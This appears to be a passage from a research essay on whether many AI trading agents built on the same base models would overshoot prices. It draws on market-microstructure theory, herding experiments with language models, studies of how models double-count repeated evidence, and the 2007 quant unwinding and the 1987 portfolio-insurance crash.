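For the price to overshoot here, the other side of the trade must also misjudge the crowd. This is less plausible because the other side has good reasons to get it right. A market maker who sells shares worth $101 for $105 makes a large profit, and a competitor who had judged the crowd correctly could undercut it and still make money. Kyle notes that two competing bidders who see the order total are enough to reduce market makers' profits to zero. A big mistake is also easy to notice. In the earlier example, a market maker who expects one informed trader should typically see an order total of around 14,000 shares. Ten traders who each buy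 10,000 shares produce a total about seven times as large, which should practically never happen if the market maker's assumption is right. A smaller miscount could last longer. Three traders would order 30,000 shares, about twice the typical total, and the price would go to $107.50 before anyone had much reason to be suspicious.

Traders can also learn. Hong and Rady model informed traders who are unsure how liquid the market is and judge it partly from prices. When the price moves far from what public news would suggest, they conclude that the market is thin and trade less aggressively. An agent that expected its order to move the price by 50 cents and saw it move by $5 might draw the same conclusion. Trading less aggressively would be the right adjustment, even though the large move came from its nine rivals' orders rather than a thin market.

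Market makers may still misprice the asset, partly because they don't know how much noise trading to expect on a given day or how good the informed traders' information is. Vives reports that Avery and Zemsky showed that uncertainty about the quality of that information can lead market makers to adjust the price too little, which makes herding and crashes possible. Kyle's market makers are also indifferent to risk, while real ones want compensation for holding a large position. They therefore charge more when everyone is buying, which moves the price beyond their estimate of the value. Vives reports that in a model by Guo and Kyle this produces excess volatility even though nobody makes a mistake. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, a fixed factor δ turns orders into price changes, so no market maker can discount orders from a crowd.

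The type of order matters just as much. Kyle's traders choose how many shares to buy before they know the price, so they can end up paying more than they think the share is worth. An agent that sets a limit of $105 cannot pay $107, however many copies of it are bidding, and if all thousand agents set that limit, their orders can't push the price above $105. The agents in Wang's tests had no such limit and bought at whatever the opening price was.

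### An error that everyone shares

A price limit only helps if the estimate behind it is sound. Suppose a thousand traders buy in proportion to their readings of the news, and each reading contains one error that all the traders share and another that is the trader's own. A shared overestimate of one dollar adds a thousand times as many orders as the same error by one trader, just as a real extra dollar of value would. The traders' own errors mostly cancel. If they are also typically a dollar, together they raise or lower the total by only about 32 times the effect of one trader's error. The market maker can't tell the shared error from real news by looking at the order total.

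The market maker can allow for the possibility that the agents' errors are correlated. Take the earlier case, in which the old estimate of $100 and the reading of $110 each have a typical error of $4. If a thousand agents share the same reading, including its error, the right price is $105. If they have a thousand independent readings that happen to average $110, it is $109.99. With an error correlation of 0.70, as among the copies of Llama in the prediction markets, it is $105.88. A market maker who deduces the average reading from the orders and treats the agents as independent will therefore set the price at $109.99, which is between four and five dollars too high in the two cases where errors are shared or correlated. This is correlation neglect by the market maker, and it can happen even if the agents are not overconfident.

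A market maker who correctly allows for traders sharing a reading still can't remove the error in it. If the report is misleading and the share is still worth $100, the price will go to $105 and stay there until better information arrives. Over many reports, though, this market maker will set prices too low as often as too high, and buying after good news will not lose money on average. Shared errors on their own make prices less accurate, but prices regularly overshoot in the direction of the news only if someone also gives the shared reading too much weight.

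Agents built on several base models fall between these cases because they share only some of their errors. *Strategic Trading in Informationally Complex Environments* (Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov, 2014) extends Kyle's one-round market to almost any pattern of correlation among traders' signals, so its model can be applied to such mixtures. The model takes the correlations as inputs, so researchers have to measure them.

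### Overrating a signal and ignoring the price

Economists have modelled overconfident human traders for decades, and their models give different answers about whether prices move too far. Much of the difference comes from different assumptions about what the traders get wrong and how many different signals there are.

Odean's *Volume, Volatility, Price, and Profit When All Traders Are Above Average* models several kinds of market in which ordinary traders, an insider or the market makers are overconfident. Overconfidence increases trading, makes markets deeper and leaves the overconfident traders worse off. Its effect on the accuracy of prices depends on who is overconfident. The extra depth fits the ten-trader illustration, in which a market maker who knows that all ten traders are buying too much raises the price only about a third as much for each share ordered as it would if the traders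 took one another into account.

Eyster and colleagues compare traders who overrate their own signals with traders who fail to learn from the price. Traders in their model decide how much to buy at each possible price, so they stop buying when the price reaches their own estimate. The table applies the model's formulas to ten traders who start from the $100 estimate and whose readings average $110. The overconfident traders think their readings have a $2 error when the error is actually $4. The last column adapts the calculation to ten traders who all hold the same reading.

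| What the traders get wrong | Price with ten independent readings | Price with one reading shared by all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $109.09 | $105.00 |
| Each overrates its own reading | $109.29 | $108.00 |
| Each ignores what the price reveals | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| Each takes the others' readings for independent ones | $109.09 (no mistake) | $109.09 |

When the readings are independent, overrating one's own hardly matters. Each trader can see from the price what the other nine think, and those nine readings count for a lot even if the trader overrates their own. When all ten hold the same reading, there are no other readings to offset the error, and the same overconfidence raises the price three dollars too far. Eyster and colleagues note in a footnote that overconfidence can also produce heavy trading, even in very large markets, if the number of signals is fixed and a large group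 of traders shares each one. A market in which thousands of agents run on a handful of base models comes close to meeting that condition.

The pattern reverses when agents ignore the price. This holds the price four dollars too low when their readings are independent, because no agent learns what the others know, but it does no harm when they all share one reading, because the others know nothing more. In the shared case, an agent that relies only on the report and buys until the price reaches its own estimate gets the right answer, even though it never takes the other agents into account. The worst result goes to the agent that tries to learn from the price and assumes that the others' buying reflects their own separate research.

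The conclusion changes again when traders have private information as well as the public report. Eyster and colleagues show that traders who ignore the price then give the public news too much weight, because they have fewer other signals to weigh against it. Suppose the old estimate is $100, the report suggests $110, and ten traders' own readings average $100, all with typical errors of $4. The right price given all this information is $100.83. But each trader weighs only the old estimate, the report and its own reading, which gives an average of $103.33. The report therefore moves the price four times as far as it should. Agents that read the same earnings report and each add a little research of their own may be close to this case. Traders who understood the pattern could profit by selling to them, and Eyster and colleagues find that markets with both kinds of trader can have more trading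 than markets in which everyone ignores the price.

Confidence may also grow over time. Daniel and colleagues assume that their overconfident investors also have what psychologists call biased self-attribution. As Vives explains it, public news that supports an investor's view raises confidence more than contrary news lowers it. Encouraging news therefore makes the investors overreact further, and the price keeps rising before it falls back. This would explain why stock returns tend to continue in the same direction for some months and reverse over some years. Vives also describes explanations that involve no irrational traders, so these patterns are weak evidence of overconfidence.

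### Crowds that nobody can count

The traders discussed so far have a fixed belief, correct or not, about how many others hold their signal. Stein's arbitrageurs can't tell how many others are in the trade, and they follow what he calls unanchored strategies, which don't start from an estimate of fundamental value. An agent that buys because it values a share at $105 has an anchor, and it stops buying when the price reaches $105. An agent that buys because shares with good news tend to keep rising has no anchor, so when the price rises it can't tell whether the opportunity has gone or the trend has begun.

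Such traders can overshoot even if they are unbiased. Suppose that 18 traders follow a strategy of this kind, and that only two of them spot the opportunity half the time, while all 18 spot it the other half. Everyone, including the market maker, plans for the average of ten. By the earlier formulas, a $1 surprise then moves the price by $0.18 when two traders buy and by $1.64 when 18 do. The average move is $0.91, the same as with ten traders every time, but the price is badly wrong on each occasion. The traders also lose money overall, because two of them gain 82 cents a share on the quiet occasions and 18 lose 64 cents a share on the crowded ones. A market maker who learned the pattern would react less to very large order totals, which would reduce these effects.

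Borrowed money can make a crowded trade more dangerous. Stein's second concern is that each trader borrows as much as suits it, without counting the harm its forced sales would do to others in the same trade. Funds with similar holdings suffered this harm in August 2007, when they all had to sell at once.

The 18 traders also make a subtler mistake when they plan for ten traders. One quiet occasion and one crowded one produce 20 purchases in total, 18 of them in the crowd. A trader who has just spotted the opportunity should therefore assign a 90% chance that all the others have spotted it too, even though large crowds form only half the time. The same reasoning applies with more force to an agent on a popular base model. Its conclusion that a share is cheap is evidence that the other copies have concluded the same, and this evidence is stronger the more alike the copies are.

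## Do AI agents notice that others hold the same evidence?

Nobody tells an agent how many other traders have reached its conclusion, so it would have to infer this from prices, other traders' orders, or the fact that a published report has many readers. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied what traders can learn from one another's orders. Their best-known result is the informational cascade, in which people stop acting on their own information because other people's earlier choices seem to outweigh it.

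### How a cascade starts, and how a moving price prevents it

Banerjee (1992) and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) gave the classic accounts of herding. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and traders take turns buying or selling one share at a fixed price of $50. Each trader has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and can see what earlier traders did but not their hints.

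The first two traders each get a good hint and buy. The third gets a bad hint, which cancels one of the two good hints she can infer from their purchases. One good hint remains, so she values the share at $70 and buys it despite her own information. The fourth trader learns nothing from her purchase, because she would have bought with either hint. He is in the same position she was in, so he buys whatever his hint, as does everyone after him, and a thousand purchases carry no more information than the first two. If undecided traders follow their own hints, the crowd settles on the wrong side about 16% of the time, even though a thousand hints combined would almost certainly reveal the true value.

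The cascade depends on the price staying at $50. Avery and Zemsky (1998) added a market maker who adjusts the price after every trade. Two purchases now raise the price to $84.48, the share's value given two good hints. The third trader values the share at $70 if her hint is bad, so she sells, and at about $93 if her hint is good, so she buys. Her trade therefore reveals her hint, and no cascade starts.

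Cascades can return if the market maker doubts that the orders contain information. In one version of the model, the market maker thinks there is only a 15% chance that anything has happened to change the share's value, while the informed traders know that something has. Two purchases then raise the price only to about $58. The third trader knows that informed traders almost certainly made those purchases, so even with a bad hint she values the share at about $69 and buys.

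In these examples the traders hold different hints, and a cascade leaves most of them unused. A thousand agents that read the same earnings report hold the same hint, so they act alike without imitating anyone. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) call this spurious herding. The orders can look identical in both cases. Agents that don't follow the crowd avoid cascades, but they can still herd spuriously.

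### Professionals and language models in the same experiment

In 2009 Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino published a laboratory test of Avery and Zemsky's model. The participants were 32 professionals from financial institutions in London, in four groups of eight. The asset was worth 0 or 100, and a white or blue signal indicated which, with 70% accuracy. In each period, participants stated what they would do if they saw white and if they saw blue. A computer then picked one participant, drew a signal, carried out the matching trade and reset the price. If a participant gave the same answer for both colours, the signal did not affect their decision.

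Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated the experiment with four language models in place of the participants: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. In each run, one model played all eight traders. The instructions mirrored those for the professionals, and the prompt listed the earlier trades. The table shows the results for two versions of the market, one where the price reacts fully to each trade and one where the market maker doubts that there is any news.

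| Share of decisions | People, price reacts fully | Models, price reacts fully | People, price reacts slowly | Models, price reacts slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed it for one colour, stayed out for the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Stayed out whatever the signal | 12% | 0.1% | 17% | 0% |
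| Traded against the signal | 3% | 0% | under 1% | 0% |

The models ignored their signals much less often than the professionals did, and whenever the models ignored theirs, they traded against the crowd. For example, one agent had a bad signal and saw that the price had fallen to 15.52. It calculated that the asset still had a 30% chance of being worth 100, for an expected value of 30, so it bought. But the price had fallen because other traders had sold on bad signals of their own, and given those signals too, the asset was worth about 7.

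Hansen and Lee had Claude 3.7 read the agents' written reasons. In nearly two thirds of them, the agent worked out the asset's value from its own signal alone, and only 10% to 24% mentioned the market trend or the trading history. Llama 3 took the history into account more often than the other models.

This habit can explain both columns of results. An agent that considers only its own signal will value the asset at either 70 or 30. As long as the price stays between those figures, it will buy on good news and sell on bad, which counts as rational. In the slow market the price stayed close to 50, so nearly every decision counted as rational. In the other market the price often moved outside that range, and the same habit produced irrational trades. The 97% may therefore reflect where the price was more than how well the models reasoned.

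The habit also lowered their payoffs. In the slow market, following the crowd would have been the better choice in 37% of the agents' decisions, but they never did it. When Hansen and Lee added a line to the prompt explaining when theory favoured herding, the agents herded in 47% of all decisions, out of the 82% in which it was the better choice. Their average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. This shows that the agents can follow such advice, but not that they could have worked it out themselves, since the prompt contained the reasoning.

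Changing the colours had a larger effect. With green for good news and red for bad, the results were about the same as with white and blue. With red for good news and green for bad, a quarter of all decisions went directly against the signal. These came from Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, whereas Claude 3.7 behaved much as before. Eight copies of Claude 3.5 would have sold together on good news because each associated red with loss. This is a small but clear example of an error that all copies of a model share. All four models are now old, and Claude 3.7's better result suggests that this weakness may fade.

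### When the signals are the same

Hansen and Lee take their results as an early sign that AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. That is a fair reading when agents have separate information. The computer in their experiment drew each signal independently, so an agent that stuck to its own signal added new information to the price.

Suppose instead that all eight agents see a single shared white signal. That evidence justifies a price of 70, and there is a 30% chance that the asset is worthless. The market maker in the experiment treats every purchase as separate evidence, so if all eight agents buy, the price rises to 99.9. Each purchase would count as rational in the table because each agent followed its signal.

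Whether the agents would buy all the way up depends on how they interpret the others' trades. An agent that values the asset at 70 and ignores everyone else has no reason to buy once the price reaches 70, which happens after the first purchase. The flaw that Hansen and Lee found therefore protects the market here. An agent that follows the theory's recommendation and treats each earlier purchase as another trader's good signal will buy at any price up to 99.9. Eyster and colleagues' model gave the same ranking for ten traders with one shared reading.

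This is an inference, since nobody ran the experiment with a shared signal. A builder who wants higher profits will try to make agents learn more from other traders' orders. If the inference is right, that change makes a market of copies less stable unless the agents also learn to consider where those orders come from. The protection is also missing when orders arrive together, before the price can move, as they do at the opening after an evening announcement.

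### Reading other traders' information from the price

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* tested whether agents can work out what others know by watching the price. It used prediction markets with three traders each. Every trader received part of the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question, and the three parts together were enough to answer it. A winning share paid 1, so a price of 1 on the right answer meant it reflected all the traders' information, and a price of 0.5 meant it reflected none. As in Begin and colleagues' markets, a formula moved the price after each trade, so no agent had to wait for a trading partner.

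The private information came in four arrangements. In the easiest, a trader only had to work out one other trader's signal. The hardest was based on the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which each child sees every face but its own and has to deduce from what the others do whether its own is dirty. Eight models took part, from small open ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Eight of the twelve teams were three copies of one model. Across 1,772 markets, the median price on the right answer was close to 1 in the two easiest arrangements, 0.73 in the third and 0.5 in the hardest.

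Average performance across markets was much worse than the median, mainly because the worst fifth of markets were very inaccurate. Some priced the wrong answer as nearly certain. Teams of more capable models had fewer of these failures, although their typical market was not measurably better. Longer trading, public comments, instructions to plan ahead and a summary of what had worked in earlier markets made no significant difference.

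Another 576 markets, run in April 2026, used GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled information more often than the weaker models in the first three arrangements, but not in the hardest. When they failed, they left the price near 0.5, whereas the weaker models had been confidently wrong.

In experiments of this type, most people also manage only about two steps of reasoning about what others know, roughly where the models stopped. The study also cites Page and Siemroth (2021), who combined data from 664 laboratory markets with human traders and found that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of traders' private information.

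Current agents can often infer from a purchase that the buyer has good news. To notice a shared source, an agent must also ask whether that news is the report it has just read. Most of the arrangements did not require this, because the traders' signals were different. The hardest arrangement comes closest to requiring it, since each trader received two of three signals and any two traders had one in common. The markets failed in that arrangement, but the cause may be the depth of reasoning the puzzle requires rather than the overlap.

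Some agents seem to model their rivals' behavior without being prompted to. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash did this and used the model to earn more, and the price became more volatile.

### Opinions stated in words

Agents that ignore other traders' orders can still be very open to other people's stated opinions. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) compared twelve models' answers to problems from eight fields before and after they saw a suggested answer, over more than ten million trials. The models accepted a suggestion more readily if they had already thought it likely, and they were especially open to wrong answers that matched their own typical mistakes. In one set of logic tasks, models went along with suggestions in 93% to 100% of cases, even though they had correctly rejected the same suggestions when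 asked to check them separately.

An agent that reads other agents' writing is therefore likely to accept a copy's mistake when it appears in an analyst's note or a social media post, even though agreement from a copy is weak evidence.

Experiments outside markets have also found herding, though some of the evidence is disputed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) had agents choose items from a catalogue one after another, with earlier agents' recommendations shown as counts, and reached the conclusion in its title. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) questions designs that state the majority view outright, arguing that strong models recognise the classic conformity experiments and produce the expected behaviour. When the researchers replaced the printed counts from one such experiment with a round-table discussion, herding fell sharply and in some set-ups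 disappeared.

Together with Hansen and Lee's results, this suggests that models give too much weight to views stated to them in words and too little to what trades and prices imply. The pattern is tentative because the studies used different models and tasks. If it holds, the text an agent reads matters at least as much as the market data it sees.

### One news feed, many readers

Agents can come to hold the same evidence before any model starts to reason. Many retrieve their material through a search tool or a news feed. Tools that rank documents in similar ways return the same few articles to every agent that asks about a company, whichever base model it runs on. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) describes two systems with different architectures that read similar prices and filings and train towards similar goals. These systems may still buy the same shares after good news and sell them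 after losses.

An agent's owner is badly placed to notice that others hold the same evidence. The true risk of a strategy depends on how many other institutions run something similar on the same feed. But according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, a firm can thoroughly check its own strategy's goals and trading controls and still have no way to find out how many there are.

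News outlets also publish copies of the same stories. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-copies. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a close match at another outlet. Their sample held only about 28% of the collection, so the full share must be higher. Of 150 matched pairs they sampled, 82% had a real connection, usually a news agency's story, shared ownership or licensed content. The rest were false matches caused by text such as login pages.

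Rewriting articles hides their common source. The same text-matching program detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 200 articles that a language model had reworded. An agent with three headlines in its prompt, as in Wang's tests, may therefore have three versions of one press release and no sign that they are related.

### Counting the same report twice

Most experiments on correlation neglect in language models give a model two reports from the same source in a single prompt. They don't test whether an agent realises that other traders have read the same report.

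People are a low benchmark for AI agents here, as Enke and Zimmermann's experiment showed. In the version published in 2019, they add that most participants had the arithmetic skills to avoid double counting, and that directing participants' attention to the underlying independent signals changed their answers a great deal. Participants made errors mainly because they didn't notice that the evidence overlapped.

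A person who works with an AI system can make the same mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a person treats an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know. If the two draw on much the same material, the recommendation can lead to a worse decision than no advice at all. For example, a portfolio manager might read an earnings report, ask an agent about it and grow more confident because the agent agrees.

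Metales and colleagues tested whether copies of a report sway language models. They made up claims about invented people so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They presented each claim in one report, in three identical reports from different outlets, or in three identical reports with a note that all of them reprinted one wire story. The table shows how often the models accepted false claims.

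| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation, even when told that the copies had a common source. The number of outlets also affected their answers. When the three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always accepted a claim after one unverified report, so copies could have little further effect.

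Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note. Three copies of one report provide no more evidence than one, so its acceptance rate should have returned to 64%, but it fell to zero for both true and false claims. The model seems to have treated the note as a warning that something was wrong. An agent that reacted this way to syndicated news would discard good information.

Newer models do better and can distinguish new evidence from a repeated report. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact. In one comparison, two messengers passed on either the same original record or two separate ones. Using separate records instead of the same one shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42 and Qwen3.5-27B's by 59. For Qwen3.5-27B, repeating one report shifted choices by only 2 points, and adding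 a second messenger with the same report shifted them by 6.

But AI agents don't reliably notice when others hold the same evidence. When Zhang and colleagues arranged the evidence differently, the independence of the reports still shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. Models can also recognise a connection without acting on it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) examines this gap in medicine, where models give too much credit to papers that report on the same clinical trial. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), models saw unsupported connections more often than people did in tasks adapted from psychology, including one about investments. The models tended to mistake a larger amount of evidence for stronger evidence.

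The most exact measurements come from Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*. In their puzzles, two sources each give three yes-or-no reports about a hidden fact. Each report is right 65% of the time, and errors in reports from the same source can be correlated. The prompt gives the strength of this correlation and everything else the calculation needs. Three agreeing reports from one source count as three independent reports when the correlation is 0, as 1.70 when it is 0.3, as 1.27 when it is 0.6, and as one when it is 1.

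Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave the reports almost exactly the correct weights. Their answers were within 0.001 of the correct probability in all but one or two of 2,976 puzzles. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted the reports at every level of correlation. Even when the correlation was 1, so that the second and third reports added nothing, it treated the three as 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the starting probability.

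Shao and colleagues then told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This almost eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were pure repeats. It made Opus and Sol worse whenever later reports held some new information, because both followed the instruction and discarded that information. With uncorrelated reports, the instruction added an error about a third as large as the unavoidable error. A gentler note warning against both overcounting and undercounting did almost no harm but helped Haiku far less. Telling a model about a common source can therefore help or hurt, depending on how well the model was already doing.

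A trading agent never receives an exact figure for how closely its sources' errors are related. When the researchers replaced the numbers with a verbal description like one a prompt might contain, Opus and Sol gave the correct probability in only a third to a half of the puzzles. They still varied their weights with the strength of the relation. At the lower middle level, Opus counted three agreeing reports as 1.86 instead of 1.70, a small error compared with those of Enke and Zimmermann's participants.

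The strongest models of late 2026 can discount shared evidence very well if someone labels it as shared. A rise in the share price has no such label, so when other agents buy because of a report and push the price up, even a model with perfect arithmetic can count that report a second time.

### How sure are models of their financial forecasts?

The evidence on whether models overrate their own accuracy is somewhat more encouraging. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green, Gulen and Zhou (2024) gave language models the past returns of individual shares and asked for forecasts. The models' forecasts, like people's, extrapolated recent performance, although short-term returns tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic. But the models also gave ranges that were supposed to contain the outcome 80% of the time, and these did so at a rate closer to 80%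 than the ranges people give in surveys.

Those models are now several generations old. More recent results come from prediction markets rather than share prices, and they differ by model. Begin and colleagues' Llama agents were far more confident than their accuracy justified. The newest models in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* stayed near 0.5 on the questions they could not solve, as a well-calibrated trader should. If that carries over to shares, better models will make fewer bets based on badly overconfident estimates.

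Even a well-calibrated agent with an accurate forecast can underestimate how many competitors have made the same one. Calibration tests would not detect this error, because they only compare forecasts with outcomes.

### Telling agents that the others are copies

The most direct test would be to tell agents that the other traders run on the same model and have read the same news, and see whether they place smaller orders. There appears to be no published trading experiment of this kind. Hansen and Lee's groups consisted of copies of the same model, as did most of the teams in the information-pooling markets, but neither study was designed to measure how agents behave when they know the others are copies.

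The nearest evidence is from simple games. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone. They told the models that they were playing against either another AI agent or themselves. Models told they were playing against themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) also uses a game to test whether models play differently when told that their opponents are "like you". Models can evidently respond to information about who they are playing, but how much they cooperate in a game is a poor guide to how much they would buy as traders.

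A trading version would be easy to run, and theory provides a benchmark. In the one-round market described earlier, each of ten traders with the same signal should buy about a third of what a lone trader would, and each of a thousand should buy about 3%. The experiment would need at least three groups of agents: one told nothing about the others, one told that the others are copies, and one told that the others are copies and have read the same report. The third group matters because copies with separate information should cut their orders much less. If the second and third groups cut their orders by the same amount, they are reacting to the word "copies" the way Gemini 2.5 Pro reacted to the note about the wire story.

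## What happened when earlier automated traders turned out to be alike?

Computer programs were placing orders on stock exchanges decades before modern language models existed. Several times, traders who had developed their programs separately found that they held much the same positions. The episode most like the thousand-agent case took place in one week of August 2007, among hedge funds whose managers kept their methods secret from one another.

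### August 2007

These quantitative equity funds, or "quants", used statistical models to choose among hundreds or thousands of shares. The hardest-hit funds were market-neutral, which means they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others. Selling short means selling borrowed shares, which is profitable if the price falls before the seller buys them back. When the whole market drops, a market-neutral fund's gains on its short positions should roughly cancel its losses on the shares it owns, so its results should depend only on how well it chooses shares.

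Outsiders could not see what the funds held. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, therefore built a simple strategy of the same general type and calculated how it would have performed. Each day it buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better:

weight of a share = −(its return yesterday − the average return yesterday) / number of shares

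If the average share rose 1% yesterday, the strategy buys a share that fell 3% and puts twice as much money into it as into one that fell 1%. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral. It makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse, for example after someone sold a large block in a hurry and briefly pushed the price too low. It loses money when the moves continue, as they do when a large fund closes a similar portfolio over several days, selling the shares that have already fallen and buying back those that have risen. A loss in the simulated strategy can therefore be a sign that someone is closing such a portfolio.

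The table gives the strategy's returns when a fund invests only its own money. Many funds borrowed heavily to take larger positions, which Khandani and Lo consider more realistic for 2007.

| Day | $100 bought and $100 sold short per $100 of own money | $400 bought and $400 sold short per $100 of own money |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
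| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

In 2006 the less leveraged version had a daily standard deviation of 0.52%, and Friday's gain was more than 11 times that. Yet on Tuesday and Wednesday the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, rose, and nothing remarkable happened in bonds, currencies or commodities. The index fell sharply only on Thursday, by 2.95%. The press reported that some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds had lost 5% to 30% for the month to date. Goldman Sachs's finance chief spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Khandani and Lo reply that such improbable events mainly show that the risk estimates were wrong.

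A fund did reasonably well if its lenders were willing to let it keep its positions the same size all week. Starting with $100 of its own money and the larger positions, it would have fallen below $73 on Thursday night and ended Friday with about $96. A fund that halved its positions on Wednesday evening would have ended with about $90, and one that closed them on Thursday evening would have locked in a loss of more than a quarter.

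### How separate funds came to hold the same shares

Khandani and Lo point out that quantitative managers searched the same historical data and so tended to find the same patterns. For example, shares that looked cheap relative to the company's accounts had done well, and six-month price trends had tended to continue. Many managers also used risk software from the same few suppliers, including MSCI Barra and Northfield, which would have made their portfolios more alike. Managers still had some reason to think of their strategies as their own, because each firm wrote its own programs, kept them secret and disclosed little about its holdings. AI trading agents built on one base model would have more in common than these firms' programs did, because they would share the part that forms the judgement.

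The strategy's falling profits were a sign that others had found it too. The simulated version earned an average of 1.38% a day before costs in 1995, 0.57% in 1998 and 0.13% in 2007. In Kyle's model, profits fall when more traders use the same signal. By the start of 2007, the two relevant categories of hedge fund in Khandani and Lo's data managed more than $160 billion. Khandani and Lo also attribute part of the decline in profits to calmer markets and changes in how exchanges worked.

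Funds typically responded to lower profits by borrowing more. A fund using the simulated strategy would have needed positions about four and a half times as large in 2007 as in 1998 to earn the same return on its own money. Its risk estimates came from past prices, from a period with no large, hurried sale of such portfolios, so they left out the risk from other funds holding the same shares.

### The unwinding hypothesis

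Khandani and Lo's explanation begins with someone hurriedly closing one or more large market-neutral portfolios. The owner may have been a fund or bank trading desk that needed cash after losing money on risky mortgages. Shares in large companies are easier to sell than mortgage investments, so it sold the shares.

Closing the portfolio meant selling the shares it owned, which lowered their prices, and buying back the shares it had sold short, which raised theirs. Every fund with a similar portfolio lost money on both. Some then reached their own loss limits or their lenders' limits and cut their positions, which moved prices further in the same direction. By Thursday evening this trading had mostly stopped or new investors had stepped in, and on Friday prices moved most of the way back.

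Khandani and Lo use a thought experiment to show that similar positions are enough to spread losses between funds, even if nobody is overconfident. In it, many funds buy every share with an odd identification number and sell short every share with an even one. This strategy uses no information about any company, but if one large fund closes its portfolio, all the others lose money.

Khandani and Lo inferred this sequence from prices and from the results that some funds reported voluntarily. They had no trading records from the affected funds or their lenders, and they call their conclusions tentative. The quick reversal supports their explanation, because real bad news about the companies would have had a more lasting effect. The pattern of losses across companies also supports it. The strategy lost 9.33% in three days in one group of fairly small companies, compared with 6.85% across all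 shares. Shares in the smallest companies are hard to trade in bulk and those in the largest offered little profit, so the funds probably concentrated on companies in between.

The first seller and its reason for selling are still unknown. Khandani and Lo accept that several quantitative managers might have decided to borrow less at the same time, without realising how crowded their strategy was. That would be closer to the worry about AI agents than a forced sale by one fund. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) left the episode out of their comparison in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes* because there are no hard data on the size of the sales.

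Khandani and Lo (2011) later re-examined the episode using records of individual transactions. They found signs of a brief round of unwinding on the morning of August 1 and a longer one on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m., a day before the losses showed up in the daily figures. They concluded that firms acting as market makers withdrew money starting on August 8, leaving fewer traders to take the other side of trades. The new data make a mass sell-off more plausible, but the analysis still relies on simulated portfolios.

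The same strategy had no unusual losses in August 1998, when Russia's default caused huge losses at hedge funds that traded bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest three possible reasons: fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares, less money followed strategies like this one, and funds borrowed less. Traders were presumably alike in 1998 too, but their similarity did little harm visible in share prices.

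### October 1987: a strategy that everyone knew about

Twenty years earlier, many investors had knowingly used the same selling rule, called portfolio insurance. It limited losses by selling as the market fell and buying as it rose, usually with stock-index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the whole market. In Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a member of the official task force on the October 1987 crash recalls that the task force found $60 billion to $90 billion of shares covered by such programs.

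Suppose investors follow a rule to sell 5% of their holdings after the market falls by 3%. If they hold $75 billion in total, a 3% fall produces $3.75 billion of sell orders, whatever the shares are worth. If those orders push the price down again, the rule leads to more selling. Federal Reserve History's *Stock Market Crash of 1987* describes initial losses leading to further rounds of selling in this way, and lists portfolio insurance as one of several likely causes.

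The product's best-known academic defenders, Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, replied that the insurers' sales on October 19 came to only 0.2% of the stock market's value, which seemed far too little to lower prices by 20%. Kyle and Obizhaeva think this reasoning underestimates price impact in very active markets. In their theory, trading runs much faster in the stock market as a whole than in one company's shares. If it runs 225 times as fast, selling 5% of a day's volume in index futures is like selling 5% of the daily volume in a single share every day for 225 days. On that basis, the insurers' sales would have lowered prices by about 17%, roughly half the 32% fall that Kyle and Obizhaeva report for the crash.

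According to Kyle and Obizhaeva, market participants had discussed the danger of portfolio insurance before the crash and dismissed it. So they knew the strategy was shared but underestimated what would happen when everyone used it at once. AI agents could make the same mistake even after being told that the other traders are copies.

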